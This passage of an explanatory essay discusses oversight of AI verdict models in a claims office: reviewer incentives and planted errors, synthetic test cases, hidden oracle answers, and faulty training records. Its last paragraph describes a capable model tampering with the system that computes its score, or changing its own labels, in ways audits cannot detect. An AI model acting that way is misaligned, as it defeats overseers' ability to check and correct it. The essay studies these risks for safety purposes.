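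Officers can also stop trying. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies reviewers who see an AI system's answer and can accept it without checking. Suppose a careful check takes effort that a reviewer values at £1 and always reveals any mistake, and the employer pays only for correct final answers. If the system errs once in 100 cases, checking raises the reviewer's chance of being paid by one percentage point, so the payment has to be at least £100 per correct answer to make checking worthwhile. If the system errs once in 1,000 cases, the payment has to be at least £1,000. More elaborate payments based on accuracy don't solve the problem either.

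Their solution is to plant cases in which the system's answer is wrong and pay reviewers a bonus for correcting them. If 5% of cases are planted and the bonus is £20, a reviewer earns an average of £1 per careful check, however accurate the system is. The planted mistakes have to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them. An officer who can't see the model's answer has nothing to copy, but the office can still include files with known answers to check whether she reads them carefully.

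Sometimes the officers can't judge a case at all, perhaps because the model has changed the world they work in or because a decision is needed before they can learn enough. Arbital's *Synthesizing training data* suggests preparing for this. One system invents cases that look as if they came from the near future, a second tries to distinguish them from real cases, and people label the convincing ones before the model encounters anything similar. Christiano admits the scheme is "not very good" but thinks it shows the problem isn't impossible in principle.

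The office could try a simple version of this before the new income limit takes effect. It could invent 200 claims from people who earn between £20,000 and £22,000, and have officers decide them under the new rule. The model would learn far more about the change from these decisions than from three random audits. The office would still need the audits, because nobody knows how closely the invented claims resemble the real ones that will arrive.

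### Whose verdict is on record?

Hiding one model's answer may not be enough if other models have influenced the case. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle a question when the first oracle's answer to it has been hidden, because the first might then predict how people will react to the second's answer. A commenter on Dai's post describes a version in which many owners each build a counterfactual oracle and hide its answers at random. The other oracles' answers remain public, so each oracle learns from cases the others have influenced.

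Suppose the claims office, the housing office and the tax office all use verdict models, and an officer can see all three results in a claimant's file. If each office independently hides its model's answer in 1% of cases, all three are hidden in only one case in a million. If the offices share a single random draw, all three are hidden in 1% of cases. Even in those cases, the models may still influence officers indirectly, for example if years of reading the models' answers in other files have changed officers' habits.

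Training also uses only what the computer recorded, which may differ from what the officer decided. Suppose the software enters "refuse" whenever an officer leaves a file open for more than an hour. A model trained on these records will learn to refuse the claims that take longest to read. Random selection doesn't help, because the same fault affects every audit. The office would have to compare some records with the officers' own notes.

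Alex Turner raised a more serious version of this problem in the comments on Dai's post. A physical system computes the model's score, and a capable enough model might find a way to tamper with that system. As long as tampering is impossible, a model that tries to match the officer's honest verdict behaves identically to one that tries to get a good score by any means, so developers can't tell them apart through audits. Dai replied that storing the answer in a protected place and comparing it with an independent label by a simple calculation should greatly reduce the risk. He later conceded that even a model that aims to match the real label might try to change the label itself. Developers need a model that tries to match the label while behaving as if it had no influence over it, and Dai wasn't sure that training could reliably produce one.
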